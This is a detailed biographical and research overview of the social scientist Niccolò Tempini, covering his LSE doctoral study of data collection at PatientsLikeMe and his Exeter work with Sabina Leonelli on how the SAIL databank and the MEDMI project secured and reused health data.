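# Niccolò Tempini: career and research, from information systems at the LSE to data studies at Exeter

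## Career from the LSE to Exeter and present post

Niccolò Tempini is a social scientist at the University of Exeter who studies how organisations collect data about people, mostly about their health, and what happens when researchers elsewhere want to reuse those data. In early December 2026, the *Egenis members* page, the staff list of Exeter's research centre for the life sciences, gave Tempini's post as Associate Professor (Sociology & Philosophy of Data). The page also puts "Professor" before Tempini's name, but it does this for nearly every associate professor, so the title does not mean a full professorship. The promotion is recent, as Tempini was still signing emails as a senior lecturer in March 2025.

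Tempini completed a doctorate at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) on PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients record their illnesses and compare them with other people's. They then worked at Exeter with the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli on how researchers secure and reuse health data. They also contributed to a 2022 report with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research institute, on how research ethics committees review AI and data science research.

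### Information systems and data studies

When Tempini moved from London to Exeter, he also moved from information systems to data studies. Information systems researchers study how organisations build and use information technology. The field often sits in management departments, as it did at the LSE. Its researchers usually start with a firm or public agency that brings in a new system, look at how staff work with it or around it, and try to explain the results. Data studies is a looser label for research in sociology and philosophy on how people make, move, use and govern data. Its researchers tend to follow the data, often beyond the organisation that first recorded them.

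When a hospital introduces electronic patient records, someone from information systems might ask why nurses fill in some fields carefully and skip others, and whether a better form would produce better records. Someone from data studies might look at the same records two years later, when an epidemiologist who has never seen the hospital uses them to study asthma. They might ask whether a blank field means the patient was healthy or the nurse was busy, and who agreed to this second use.

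Most of the questions on the University of Exeter's *Data, Knowledge and Artificial Intelligence* page, which dates from May 2025 or earlier, are of the second sort. They include what counts as data in biology and biomedicine, how scientists assess data quality, and how researchers who study the deep past build a case from thin and degraded evidence. Exeter also has a Data Studies Group, which Leonelli coordinated. Exeter describes the subject of its *Data Governance, Algorithms and Values* page as the philosophy of data-intensive science and the history and social study of what happens to "big data" as they travel.

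Information systems and data studies overlap, and Tempini's doctoral thesis already belonged to both. Its subject was how to run a social media network so that its members produce useful information. This is a management problem, but the network was producing medical research, so philosophers of science have as much reason to care about it as management scholars do.

### London

The best record of the London years is the thesis, especially its acknowledgements. Tempini (2014), in *Governing Social Media*, recalls being an MSc student in late 2009 in a class that Aleksi Aaltonen taught. Aaltonen, whom Tempini jokingly calls an "academic big brother", later became a co-author. Tempini then did a doctorate in the LSE's Information Systems and Innovation Group, part of the Department of Management. The thesis is dated October 2014 and Tempini says the work took four years, so it must have begun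 around 2010.

Jannis Kallinikos supervised the project from its early phases, and Tempini says Kallinikos's writing greatly influenced it. Two other members of the group, Carsten Sørensen and Antonio Cordella, read drafts and took Tempini on to teach several courses with them. Tempini also helped coordinate the Information Systems Research Forum and attended the 2013 doctoral consortium of the International Conference on Information Systems.

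The thesis is a collection of four papers with an introduction, a common format in management research. Tempini wrote two of the papers alone. The declaration at the front lists his share of the others as 40% of the paper with Aaltonen and 60% of the one with Kallinikos. When the thesis was finalised, both joint papers had been published, in the *Journal of Information Technology* and *Information Systems Research*. A third paper was in press at *The Information Society*, and the fourth was under review. A new PhD with that publication record was well placed for a post in a management department.

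The acknowledgements give some idea why Tempini went elsewhere. During the doctorate they were also affiliated with the Department of Social Science, Health and Medicine at King's College London. There they presented the work several times, took comments on drafts, and met other researchers through a network on citizen participation in science and medicine. Tempini calls the help of two people there, Nikolas Rose and Barbara Prainsack, "crucial". Both are social scientists who write about medicine and the life sciences. So by 2014 Tempini had spent years presenting a study of an information system to people interested mainly in medicine.

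Tempini also thanks Sabina Leonelli in the acknowledgements, writing that the sight of a new project ahead was "strong motivation for the final push".

### Exeter: research fellow, then senior lecturer

Tempini does not name that project. The most likely candidate is one that Leonelli had begun at Exeter a few months earlier with European Research Council funding. According to the University of Exeter's *The Epistemology of Data-Intensive Science* page, it ran from 1 March 2014 to 28 February 2019 with funding of £886,696. The project was about how research practices change when scientists produce data on a much larger scale, and how they turn that data into useful knowledge. Tempini's papers from the following years fit that description closely.

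Tempini's first post at Exeter was a research fellowship at Egenis. The research centre began in 2003 as the Centre for Genomics in Society, with the philosopher of biology John Dupré as director and support from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the main public funder of social science in Britain. Genomics is now one of many topics studied there. According to the University of Exeter, the centre's philosophers, social scientists and scientists study the life sciences and their ethical, social and political consequences in four strands: biology and environment; data, knowledge and AI; health and biomedical research; and mind, body and culture. Tempini, who had trained in information systems, joined colleagues who treat databases as part of how scientists come to know things.

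The seminar notice for *Concealment and Discovery* (Tempini, 2018) lists Tempini as Research Fellow in Data Science at Egenis. The talk, given at the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities in Oxford on 9 May 2018, presented joint work with Leonelli on information security. Tempini's next post, which began some time after the talk, was Senior Lecturer in Data Studies, still at Exeter. In British universities, a research fellow usually only does research, often for the length of a particular grant, while a senior lecturer also teaches and normally has a permanent job. "Data Studies" also suits the work better than "Data Science", since Tempini studies the people and institutions that handle data.

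Tempini's publications changed field more gradually. *Niccoló Tempini*, a bibliography compiled by machine on the website csauthors.net, lists a 2016 paper on information security and "data journeys", meaning the movement of data from where people produce them to where others reuse them, with the changes made on the way. Data journeys are Leonelli's subject, but the paper went to the International Conference on Information Systems, whose doctoral consortium Tempini had attended in 2013. The fourth thesis paper, "Till data do us part", came out in *Information and Organization* in 2017. Its subtitle had changed from one about sociality and medical objects to one about how infrastructures create value from data. By 2021 Tempini was publishing on health and environmental data in *Synthese*, a philosophy journal.

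Alongside Egenis, Tempini has worked within Exeter's Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence (IDSAI). Egenis is a community of researchers with a shared subject, while IDSAI serves the whole university. According to the University of Exeter's *About us* page, the institute dates from 2018 and helps staff in any department take up research and commercial work in data science and AI. It runs seminars and a network for early-career researchers, and connects academics with industry and government. Tempini has worked on the social implications of AI, which the institute covers along with the technical side.

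### The Turing fellowship

In 2018 Exeter also joined the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, which works through a network of partner universities. Turing Fellows are established researchers who keep their posts at these universities and spend part of their time at the institute's London headquarters. They contribute to its research programme by starting joint projects and bringing in outside funding.

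Tempini held the fellowship at least twice. The University of Exeter's *Exeter academics secure prestigious Alan Turing Institute Fellowships*, of 10 October 2018, lists Tempini and Leonelli among 22 researchers whose two-year terms began that autumn. Three years later, the university's *New cohort of Exeter academics secure prestigious Alan Turing Institute Fellowships* lists Tempini among 40 fellows. Of these, 35 had new 12-month awards from 1 October 2021, and five had kept their fellowships through existing work with the institute. The list does not separate the two groups, so it is unclear whether Tempini was a fellow from autumn 2020 to autumn 2021.

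Its end date is less clear. A twelve-month term from October 2021 would have ended in September 2022, but the University of Exeter's *Dr Federico Botta* page lists a term from October 2021 to September 2024 for at least one member of that cohort, the data scientist Federico Botta. Tempini's term may also have run until September 2024.

Tempini's Turing Fellowship is almost certainly over. The University of Exeter keeps separate lists of its current and former fellows. Its *Exeter Turing Fellows* page had six names in July 2026, and Tempini's was not among them. In November 2026, its *Exeter Turing Alumi* [sic] page listed Tempini among former fellows who remain active with the institute. It gives Tempini's topics as the social role of data in health AI, and "soft methodologies" for designing and developing data analytics infrastructure. Two other pages have suggested that the fellowship continues.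 The university's *Dr Niccolò Tempini* profile still said "Turing Fellow" in November 2025, but it is poor evidence for anything recent, because it gives an older name for the department and invites readers to find Tempini on Twitter, a name the platform dropped in 2023. The CHAI Hub's *Meet the Team* page also described Tempini as a Turing Fellow in March 2026.

### Present role and projects

*Lecturer post* (Anand, 2025) is a mailing-list message forwarding an email that Tempini sent on 27 March 2025 to advertise a permanent lectureship in the philosophy of AI and data at Exeter. His email signature, the fullest account of his duties, gives his post as Senior Lecturer in Data Studies in the Department of Social and Political Sciences, Philosophy and Anthropology, and lists six further roles. It does not include the Turing fellowship, which suggests that the fellowship had ended by then.

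Two of the six roles concerned how other researchers train and work. Tempini was the department's Open Research Champion and led the Sociotechnical Futures and Digital Methods area of the South West Doctoral Training Partnership, through which the ESRC supports doctoral students in the region. Two other roles connected people across the university. Tempini co-led the Exeter Health Analytics Research Network and, within IDSAI, a group on data ethics, governance and openness. The IDSAI role may have changed since, as the institute now has interim strategic leads for four areas, including health and a "fair and inclusive society", and Tempini is not one of them.

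The fifth role was at Egenis, where Tempini and the philosopher Stephan Güttinger were still leading the strand on data, knowledge and AI in December 2026. Leonelli, who had led an earlier Egenis theme on data studies, had by then moved to the Technical University of Munich, so Tempini and Güttinger now direct this work at Exeter. The strand covers data quality and infrastructure, the automation of laboratory research, and the ethics of using AI systems to support human decisions.

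The last of the six, the Causality in Healthcare AI Hub (CHAI), is the largest current project. Tempini is a co-investigator and leads Exeter's part in it. The hub joins Exeter with Edinburgh, Manchester, University College London, King's College London and Imperial College London. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funds it, and it runs from 1 February 2024 to 31 January 2029, according to Imperial's *CHAI* page.

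CHAI aims to build causal models for prevention, diagnosis and treatment that clinicians can inspect. Suppose hospital records show that patients on a strong drug die more often than patients on a mild one. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest people. A model that has learned only the correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations, and would be a bad guide to treatment. Causal methods add assumptions about what influences what, and use them to estimate counterfactuals, such as what would have happened to the same patient on the other drug. The hub develops its research problems with clinical experts and policymakers.

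Tempini is the hub's Responsible Innovation and Ethics Lead. The other five members of the leadership team specialise in causal inference, machine learning or medical imaging, while Tempini brings expertise in governing and sharing research data and building the infrastructure for it. The role closely fits Tempini's earlier career, because a causal model of treatment depends on what people chose to record about patients and whether those who hold the records allow them to be linked.

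The University of Exeter's *Centre for Responsible Innovation* page also listed Tempini in September 2026, with contact details but no specific role. Several people at the centre are management scholars, and Tempini trained in a management department.

The csauthors.net bibliography stops in October 2024 and is incomplete. It omits the paper from the Oxford seminar, for example. Its latest entries are an article on the democratic potential of citizen science (2023) and two articles in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One of these proposes a framework for automated decision-making that includes the regulation of data, and the other concerns moral dilemmas inside autonomous buses. If the site's automatic matching is correct and all three are by this Tempini, some of his newer work now appears in an engineering journal.

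## Doctoral research inside the patient network PatientsLikeMe

In his doctoral thesis, Tempini examines how a company gets usable information from people it cannot direct. A website that relies on volunteers cannot require them to fill in a form, as an employer can require its staff to. In *PatientsLikeMe.com*, a summary for an LSE research festival, Tempini (2014) applied the question to his main case, asking how a patient website produces medical evidence from whatever scattered patients choose to contribute.

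Most of the answer had to lie in the technology, because the website was the company's only contact with its users. Tempini starts from an old finding in information systems research that software is bad at making people do what its designers want, and much better at stopping them from doing what its designers forbid. For example, a web form can reject an incomplete date, but it cannot make a patient remember the full one, and a patient whose entry is rejected may leave the site.

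### The pilot study: a mobile operator

The thesis begins with an easier case. Aaltonen and Tempini (2014), in *Everything Counts in Large Amounts*, studied a mobile network operator that was trying to turn its subscribers into an audience it could sell to advertisers. The operator sent advertisements to subscribers' phones and used the tiny log entries that its network generated automatically to measure how people received them.

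A single entry, such as a record that a message reached a certain handset at 10.42, is worth nothing to an advertiser. Advertisers pay for an audience, and the operator's staff had to build one by deciding what to count and how to group the results. Aaltonen and Tempini call the full set of entries a data pool. They found that the entries were only a starting point for making an audience. Tempini later took from the study the idea that people can learn things from a pool as a whole that they cannot learn from its individual entries.

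The operator's subscribers supplied their data just by using their phones, and the company did not need to know much about their lives. A patient website needs people to take the time to describe an illness in terms that researchers can compare across patients.

### Fieldwork at PatientsLikeMe

PatientsLikeMe is a for-profit company founded in 2004. Patients could join its website for free, and the site carried no advertising. The company earned its money by selling research services and access to anonymised data, mostly to pharmaceutical companies.

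Tempini spent 26 weeks at PatientsLikeMe's headquarters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between September 2011 and April 2012. *Governing PatientsLikeMe* (Tempini, 2015) explains that Tempini worked full office hours in the research and data integrity teams, among some 30 to 40 staff, and occasionally represented the company at conferences. Neither side paid the other, which left Tempini free to stop work and write notes. The material from these months includes 30 interviews of about an hour each, 128 meetings, 665 notes and 1,670 email exchanges.

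The network had more than 250,000 members by September 2014, and its staff had produced 37 publications, including editorials and reports. In one, published in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2011, they used members' data to test whether lithium carbonate helped people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nervous system, and concluded that it did not. In another, they compared compulsive gambling among members with Parkinson's disease and members with ALS, two groups that are hard to bring together in an ordinary study.

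### More data or better data

Medical researchers would like every patient to answer the same precise questions at regular intervals, but many members of PatientsLikeMe came mainly to meet people with the same illness. They entered data when it suited them, about the parts of their health that interested them. If a member reported that her pain had gone from moderate to severe, a researcher would want to know whether she had changed her medication. If she had never entered her treatments, the researcher could do little with the report. One manager liked to say "No data is not 'No' data", meaning that a blank treatment field does not show that the patient takes nothing.

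Tempini found that the company usually had to trade ease of data entry against the precision of the data.

Dates are the simplest example. The system used to require an exact date for events such as a diagnosis, but people who had been ill for decades often could not remember one. The company realised that many of them were leaving dates out, so it introduced "fuzzy dates", which let patients enter only the year, or the year and month. The company then collected more dates, though less precise ones.

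The company did the opposite with arthritis. Patients could at first add "arthritis" to their profiles, and many did, even though they had a specific type such as osteoarthritis or rheumatoid arthritis. These types differ in their biology and in how patients experience them, so a group that mixed them was of little use for research. The staff switched off the general category. New patients then had to choose a type or leave the condition out, and those who did not know their type might give up.

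In Tempini's terms, the company gained "engagement" from fuzzy dates and "semantic context" from the arthritis change. Semantic context is the information that a data structure (the categories, fields and classifications a system uses to record the world) carries by distinguishing one thing from another. A database with three types of arthritis has more semantic context than a database with only one.

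Tempini pictures the trade-off as a rectangle whose sides are engagement and semantic context, and whose area is how much the whole pool of data could reveal. Fuzzy dates increase engagement but reduce semantic context, and the arthritis change does the reverse. Either change is worth making if the area grows. The picture is helpful, but Tempini gives no measurements for either side, so readers have to trust the staff's judgement that the area did grow. The company's best measure, "patient-outcome years", combined the volume and density of members' reports on their health, and the staff were not entirely satisfied with it.

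Tempini calls this continual adjustment of a data collection system "information cultivation". Its aim is to get informative data from users whom nobody can direct. The staff looked at the data that came in after each change and adjusted the system again. Some changes extended the pool of data by drawing in more patients or more entries from each, while others enriched it by making the categories more exact. Occasionally the company used compulsion, as when it prevented members who had not updated their symptoms for more than 30 days from adding a new one until they had done so.

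### How a symptom becomes a category

Symptom tracking on the site underwent both kinds of change. When PatientsLikeMe served only people with ALS, it offered them a fixed list of 40 symptoms that clinical experts had drawn up. Members had many other complaints, often because they had other illnesses too, so the company let them propose symptoms in their own words. By the time of the fieldwork, the site had about 7,000 symptom categories, nearly all from patients' requests.

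Kallinikos and Tempini (2014), in *Patient data as medical facts*, describe how a patient records her symptoms on PatientsLikeMe. Her profile starts with five symptoms that the system gives everybody: anxious mood, depressed mood, fatigue, insomnia and pain. When she adds a condition, the system may add symptoms typical of it. She rates each symptom as none, mild, moderate or severe. She can also link a symptom to a treatment, either because she takes the treatment for that symptom or because she thinks the treatment causes it.

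If a patient has a symptom that is not on her profile, she types it into a search box, which corrects her spelling as she types. Typing "ancious" brought up "anxious mood", with 251,331 patients, followed by "less anxious" with four and "stiffness in legs when anxious" with two. The first number is nearly the entire membership, presumably because everyone received that symptom on joining, so it doesn't measure how many members were anxious. Because patients can write their own categories, some categories have too few people for anyone to learn much from them.

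If no existing symptom fits, a patient can request a new one. A member of staff, usually a nurse, pharmacist or biologist, then tries to work out what she means. The reviewer searches the database and medical reference works, reads her profile, and may write to her with questions. In one case a patient had entered "swelling". The reviewer saw from the profile that the patient was taking Copaxone, a drug injected under the skin, and concluded that the swelling was at the injection site. The database already had a category for that, so the reviewer merged the new entry into it, and the patient's data were then counted with those of other people who had the same side effect.

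Reviewers could also approve a request as a new category, or split an entry such as "toothache cognitive impairment" into two. They archived a request if the patient never answered their questions. Reviewers told patients about their decisions, and patients often objected when they thought their own wording described the experience better. Tempini notes that such decisions could lead people to stop using the site or ask the company to delete their data.

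In the last step, coding, staff linked each new category to expert classifications such as ICD-10, the World Health Organization's list of diseases and health problems. "Anxiety with telephone" received the code for specific phobias, as did "needle anxiety" and fear of heights. Researchers could then count these together or separately. Coding took a great deal of skilled work, but it recovered much of what had been lost by using an open list, because patients kept their own words and researchers still got groups large enough to analyse.

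A shared code can hide important differences, though. The staff had filed both "no motivation" and "not caring further if I die" under the ICD-10 code for demoralisation and apathy. The original words stay in the database, but a researcher who counts by code alone would treat a possible sign of suicidal thoughts as low motivation.

Social denomination is Tempini's term for defining and redefining categories of people and things through data so that they can be counted together. The term comes from arithmetic, where fractions can be added once they have a common denominator. Similarly, the company could add up patients once they had a common category. The reviewer's decision in the swelling case made one patient countable in this way, and the arthritis change did the same for thousands of possible future members at once.

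Statisticians have always worked this way, as Tempini acknowledges, but a social media company can redraw its categories every week, and those categories also affect who meets whom. PatientsLikeMe linked members through the data they had in common, so when it switched off the general arthritis category, it also changed the groups in which new arthritis patients would find each other. Someone who wants advice on opening jars with sore hands may not care which type of arthritis the other person has.

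### Patient data as medical facts

In a hospital or a clinical trial, a patient describes a symptom, and a clinician decides what it is and records it. On PatientsLikeMe, patients enter their symptoms themselves, mostly without supervision. When the existing categories don't fit, nurses and pharmacists on the staff step in, without examining the patient. Doctors mainly help design the data collection and use the data for research. Kallinikos and Tempini conclude from this that patients have become regular collaborators on whom the experts' work depends, and that networks like this one could complement established medical research or offer an alternative to it.

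They also explain why patients kept coming back to do this unpaid work. A symptom's page listed other members who reported it, and the site used patients' data to suggest people they might want to meet. Members who entered nothing were hard to find. Each new entry improved a patient's chances of meeting someone, and the people she met gave her a reason to return and enter more. Kallinikos and Tempini call this computed sociality, social contact that a platform creates by running calculations on its members' data.

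The phrase "medical facts" in their title overstates what the procedure can establish. Review and coding help ensure that a label means roughly the same thing for everyone who has it, but they cannot confirm that a patient really has the symptom or remembers correctly when it began, or reveal what she has left out. One of the company's researchers gave the example of a member who lists her current complaints but forgets to mention an advanced breast cancer that she survived ten years earlier. An executive said that the rare entries probably contained patient error, a little fraud and "really interesting stuff", and that these were hard to tell apart.

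Kallinikos and Tempini write that it is hard to judge how stable the new arrangements are, and they suspect that something important may be lost when medical expertise has such a limited role.

### An ambiguous kind of inclusion

Tempini concludes in his thesis that social media technology supports wider inclusion only "ambiguously". Patients on PatientsLikeMe do more than patients in most medical studies, because they enter the data and propose most of the categories. But the company decides which categories to keep based on the information it wants to produce, and members cannot see the codes that connect their words to everyone else's.

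The way the company funded its research is perhaps better evidence for Tempini's conclusion. Establishing which symptoms are typical of a condition and which questionnaires suit it is expensive, and Tempini reports that the company mostly did this work when a funded project paid for it. As a result, only a minority of conditions had their own symptom lists. Patients were likely to get better tools, and to produce more useful data, if their disease interested a drug company.

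Tempini deliberately left most of the ethical questions out of this early work, arguing that social scientists should lay detailed empirical foundations first. Tempini returned to some of these questions in *PatientsLikeMe* (2017), an encyclopedia entry that reviews the public criticism of the company, much of it about privacy. Outsiders could not see patients' profiles, but anyone who registered could browse all of them, and the company had more than once caught intruders, including journalists and academics, copying data from the site. Removing names before selling data is weak protection for people with rare diseases, whom a determined buyer might identify from the rest of the record.

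Other critics objected that the company urged patients to share their data while keeping commercial control of it. Some also pointed out that it did not pay the patients who produced the data. Tempini partly defends the company on pay, arguing that such a network is expensive to run and that a single entry has no fixed value until somebody uses it. This is a fair reply to demands for a fee per entry, but it does not settle who should control or profit from the pooled data.

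### How far one company can support the claims

Tempini offers information cultivation as an account of a wide class of organisations that depend on social media to produce information from large and changing publics. The basic trade-off probably exists wherever volunteers fill in structured forms. Surveys, for example, lose respondents when their questionnaires are longer and more exact.

PatientsLikeMe is an unusual case, however. Many of its members were seriously ill and had strong reasons to describe their condition in detail. The company also sold research, so imprecise categories hurt its business. A network funded by advertising can learn a good deal from what people click on, without asking them to classify anything. It may be more like the mobile operator, and the tension between getting precise data and keeping users willing to provide it should be weaker there.

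Tempini's method is also better at building explanations than at testing them. Tempini started from events that seemed to need explaining, worked back to a likely cause, and then discussed it with staff. Because the interviews were with employees, the research gives a firmer account of why the company changed a category than of why a patient left. Studying a second patient network, preferably one with a different source of income, would have properly tested the explanations. The mobile operator differs from PatientsLikeMe in too many ways to provide that test.

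### Later papers and the company's later history

By April 2026, *Everything counts in large amounts*, the paper from the pilot study, had 55 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications, but that doesn't mean anyone has tested its account of data pools.

The 2017 version of the fourth thesis paper, "Till data do us part", still draws on PatientsLikeMe. In it Tempini asks what kinds of value people create by using and reusing the data, and argues that changes to the system can affect those uses in ways that are hard to predict.

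In 2019 Tempini and the philosopher of science David Teira published "Is the genie out of the bottle?", an article in *Economy and Society* about digital platforms and the future of clinical trials. Platforms matter to trials partly because patients who compare their symptoms online may be able to work out whether they are receiving the drug or a placebo, which many trials keep from them.

PatientsLikeMe took a large investment from the Chinese company iCarbonX in 2017. Two years later the US government made iCarbonX sell its stake on national security grounds, and the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group bought PatientsLikeMe.

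## Research with Sabina Leonelli on how health data are secured and reused

At Exeter, Tempini and Sabina Leonelli studied how researchers reuse health data collected for other purposes. PatientsLikeMe wrote its own forms and could change them when its researchers were dissatisfied with the data, but an epidemiologist who reuses patient records has to work with what a nurse or GP wrote years earlier while treating someone. The epidemiologist also depends on the people who hold the records agreeing to share them.

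In *Sabina Leonelli*, a profile from her years as co-director of Egenis, Leonelli lists research on how big and open data affect science and on how plant data circulate around the world. Her work with Tempini was part of her European Research Council project on data-intensive science. The grant paid for most of the research and the full cost of publishing *Data Journeys in the Sciences*, the book they edited at the end of the project (Leonelli and Tempini, 2020).

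### From one platform to data journeys

Leonelli calls the route that data take from collection to reuse a data journey. For example, a GP may measure a patient's blood pressure and type in the reading. The practice sends it to a databank, where staff remove the patient's name. An analyst puts it in a table with thousands of others, and a statistician compares the readings with rainfall. At each stage someone decides what to keep and what to change, and the statistician's conclusions depend on all of those decisions.

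In the doctoral research, Tempini had asked how one company's choice of categories shaped its data. The idea of a journey extends that question to several organisations with different aims, none of which controls the whole route. In *Science Through the “Golden Security Triangle”*, Tempini (2016) made the connection explicit, citing the PatientsLikeMe study to support a proposal to look at every step of the work on data. Information systems researchers had tended instead to sort organisations by whether they create or aggregate data.

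The triangle in the title is a standard scheme that divides risks to data into loss of confidentiality, such as a leak, loss of integrity, such as a corrupted file, and loss of availability, such as a server crash. Security specialists mostly worry about attackers and careless staff. Tempini "flipped" the scheme to ask whether security measures could also be a risk, for example when staff protect patients by deleting details that a researcher needs. The paper was an early report on one databank, and Tempini had analysed only a few of the more than 20 interviews, so it did not answer the question.

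In *Linkage, Exploration and Gatekeeping*, Tempini and Leonelli (2016) told a conference that the results of security measures "can be at odds" with the exploratory research that people expect from big data. By 2018 they were placing more emphasis on how security can help research.

### Two kinds of security

Tempini and Leonelli's main paper, *Concealment and discovery*, appeared in *Social Studies of Science* in October 2018. They observed work at two British projects between March 2015 and January 2017, held 40 interviews with staff and users, joined meetings and read the projects' archives. They had not planned to study security, but the subject came up early.

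Tempini and Leonelli divide information security into two kinds. Infrastructural security controls access to the data and guards against theft, hacking and misuse. Epistemic security protects the data's quality as evidence. If staff recode a variable for one study and can't undo the change, they have damaged the data's epistemic security, even if no outsider sees the file. Software engineers usually look after the first kind and researchers the second, and researchers often see the engineers' rules as an obstacle. Tempini and Leonelli argue that each kind depends on the other.

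### SAIL: a databank that keeps its data

The Secure Anonymised Information Linkage (SAIL) databank at Swansea University began with a 2006 grant and a pilot covering almost 300,000 people around Swansea, then expanded to all of Wales. By the time of the fieldwork it held billions of data points on about four million residents, and its staff estimated that it had 70–80% of Welsh GP data. GPs have a duty to protect their patients' records, so SAIL's managers had to persuade them to share data, and did so with a system in which nobody at SAIL ever sees patients' names.

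A practice that contributes data splits each record in two. It sends the patient's name, date of birth, gender, address and NHS number to the NHS Wales Informatics Service, and the symptoms, test results and prescriptions to SAIL. The Informatics Service identifies the patient, replaces the identifying details with a string of letters and numbers, and sends the string to SAIL. If the same patient later appears in a hospital dataset, the service sends the same string again, so SAIL can link the hospital stay to the prescriptions without knowing who the patient is. SAIL's staff then encrypt the data a second time, which makes it much harder for anyone to match them with the names at the Informatics Service.

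Researchers anywhere in the world can apply to use the data, but they can't look at them first. They start by working out a question with a SAIL analyst who knows the relevant datasets. For a study of stroke, the analyst might ask whether to use GP, hospital or prescription data, and which clinical codes should count as a stroke. The application then goes to SAIL's management and to a review panel that includes patient representatives. Applicants have to name every variable they want and say what they will do with it. If a variable is specific enough to identify someone, the panel may ask applicants to use a coarser one. Some data providers, such as the Welsh cancer registry, also vet applications.

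Once the panel approves a project, an analyst prepares an extract with only the variables it needs. The analyst encrypts the demographic variables a third time, because a researcher with two SAIL projects could otherwise match patients across the two extracts. Researchers work on the extract remotely, inside a virtual computer with the statistical software already installed. They can't copy and paste data out of it, and SAIL can audit what they do. They can take out only aggregate results, such as tables, after a senior analyst has checked them.

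These rules make research harder at every stage. Researchers who can't browse the data are unlikely to find patterns they weren't looking for. Anonymisation makes errors slow to correct, since SAIL's staff may have to go back to the Informatics Service or the original provider. A coarser variable may hide the effect that researchers are studying.

But the compulsory conversations also prevent mistakes. An analyst may know that two datasets record the same event under different codes. Clinicians who join a project may know that GPs have a financial incentive to record certain conditions, or that doctors are cautious about diagnosing depression, so a count of diagnoses will be too low.

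### MEDMI: a project without a plan for custody

The Medical and Environmental Data Mash-up Infrastructure (MEDMI) started without arrangements like SAIL's. The Met Office and Public Health England ran it from 2013 to 2016 with Exeter's medical school and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Two research councils funded it with about £1 million. The partners wanted to link health records to weather and environmental data. They also planned a website where anyone could analyse some of the linked data in a browser.

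The first health data reached MEDMI's server three years after the project began, when the project was nearly over. Public Health England was reorganising at the time, but the main difficulty was that the partners had not settled who would look after the data or on what terms outsiders could use them. UK Biobank, which holds health data on volunteers, refused to share its source data. It offered to do the linking itself and let only named MEDMI researchers see the results. MEDMI declined because it wanted to be the place where researchers from different fields did their own linking.

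In the end, the public website ran on test data. The real health data went onto a restricted server on the Exeter campus, and researchers had to apply for access and discuss their requests with the original providers. They chose and linked data on the server and could then take the linked file away to analyse it. SAIL would not have allowed this with its patient records.

### What counts as the same place

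To link an infection to the weather, researchers need to know where the patient was. MEDMI could not guarantee enough confidentiality to use home addresses, so its researchers used the postcode of the laboratory that had tested the patient's sample. In *Where health and environment meet*, Leonelli and Tempini (2018) describe the largest study that used these postcodes. It covered 14 million laboratory records from 25 years and more than 2,000 kinds of pathogen, and let researchers compare the seasons in which different strains of the same pathogen spread.

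Some of the researchers worried that the substitute had spoiled the data, since rural patients can live far from a laboratory. In *A comparison of weather variables linked to infectious disease patterns*, Djennad, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) compared the estimated weather at each patient's home and at the laboratory for about 430,000 cases of *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, and 30,000 of *Cryptosporidium*, a waterborne parasite. The laboratory figures accounted for 99% of the variation in temperature at patients' homes and at least 96% of the variation in rainfall. The average distance from home to laboratory was only 11.9 km, but a few patients lived more than 500 km away, and in some cases the temperatures differed by as much as 10 °C.

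Tempini and Leonelli treat this as a case where a security rule led researchers to test and improve their methods. The test is reassuring about temperature and rainfall in England and Wales, but less so about anything that varies from street to street. Some of the agreement was also to be expected, because Djennad and colleagues estimated the weather at both places largely from the same weather stations. The test itself required the patients' home postcodes, so someone with access to the confidential data had to confirm that other researchers could manage without them.

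Besides confidentiality, missing data was a reason to use laboratory locations. Public Health England's database had few patient postcodes from before 2008, so a 25-year study would have needed a substitute for its early years whatever the confidentiality rules. *A mathematical, classical stratification modeling approach to disentangling the impact of weather*, a later study of *Campylobacter*, still used laboratory locations. The researchers listed this as a limitation and gave the missing patient postcodes as one reason for it.

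Leonelli and Tempini also study the more general problem of combining very different datasets. Researchers usually pick something the datasets share, such as location, and treat it as an invariant, a fixed point for lining up everything else. But "location" may mean a square on a weather grid, a GPS reading, a postcode or a census district, and these cover different areas. Time is also hard to line up, because the Met Office may have daily figures while the health data are monthly and the census is taken every ten years.

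MEDMI's developers first planned one standard method for linking all the data. One researcher explained the problem with the example of a flood, which can kill people immediately but may take months to affect survivors' mental health. To link floods to health records in advance, the developers would have to assume how long the delay is, so nobody could use the linked data to find out. MEDMI switched to a set of tools that let researchers choose how to link the data for each project. For a study of asthma and humidity, researchers chose monthly figures to match the diagnoses.

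Leonelli and Tempini conclude that researchers construct an invariant for a particular question, using what they know about the disease and how each dataset was produced. They recommend keeping linked datasets easy to take apart, so that others can check the researchers' choices. This makes more work for users, and MEDMI's new tools were harder to learn. A model that predicts outbreaks well in one setting also needs retesting before anyone relies on it in another.

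### A study that masking ruined

One small MEDMI project went badly wrong. Its researchers wanted to know whether children who live near green space are less likely to be obese. They moved the heights and weights of Welsh primary school children from SAIL to MEDMI to link them with environmental data.

Because the data were leaving SAIL, its staff had to mask small numbers. They first grouped the children by small area, then raised any low count to at least five and adjusted the totals. Suppose an area has 60 children and three of them are obese. After masking, it appears to have five obese children out of 62, and its apparent obesity rate rises from 5% to 8%. An area with one obese child would also appear to have five.

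Masking affected up to half of the data. Data on obese and rural children, the groups that mattered most to the study, were affected most, because obese children are a minority in most places and rural areas have fewer children. The researchers could no longer tell what made some areas healthier than others. They also reported that the data had become too imprecise to detect a link between obesity and rainfall that they would otherwise have expected to find.

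They suggested reversing the process next time. Data on weather and green space are not confidential, so researchers could bring them into SAIL, analyse individual households there with the panel's approval, and mask only the results. Tempini and Leonelli agree, and attribute the failure to poor planning.

### Can concealing data help discovery?

Tempini and Leonelli accept that security can delay or wreck a particular study. They argue that security still helps research as a whole, partly because providers share data only with custodians they trust and because reviews and restrictions push researchers to ask better questions.

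Good evidence supports the point about trust. SAIL could promise GPs that their data would never leave the system in identifiable form, and it got the data, while MEDMI could promise very little and waited three years. In his 2016 paper, Tempini also says that care.data, an English scheme for pooling patient records, failed because its developers neglected its relations with the wider society. Researchers who want to study GP records may realistically get none unless the data are concealed.

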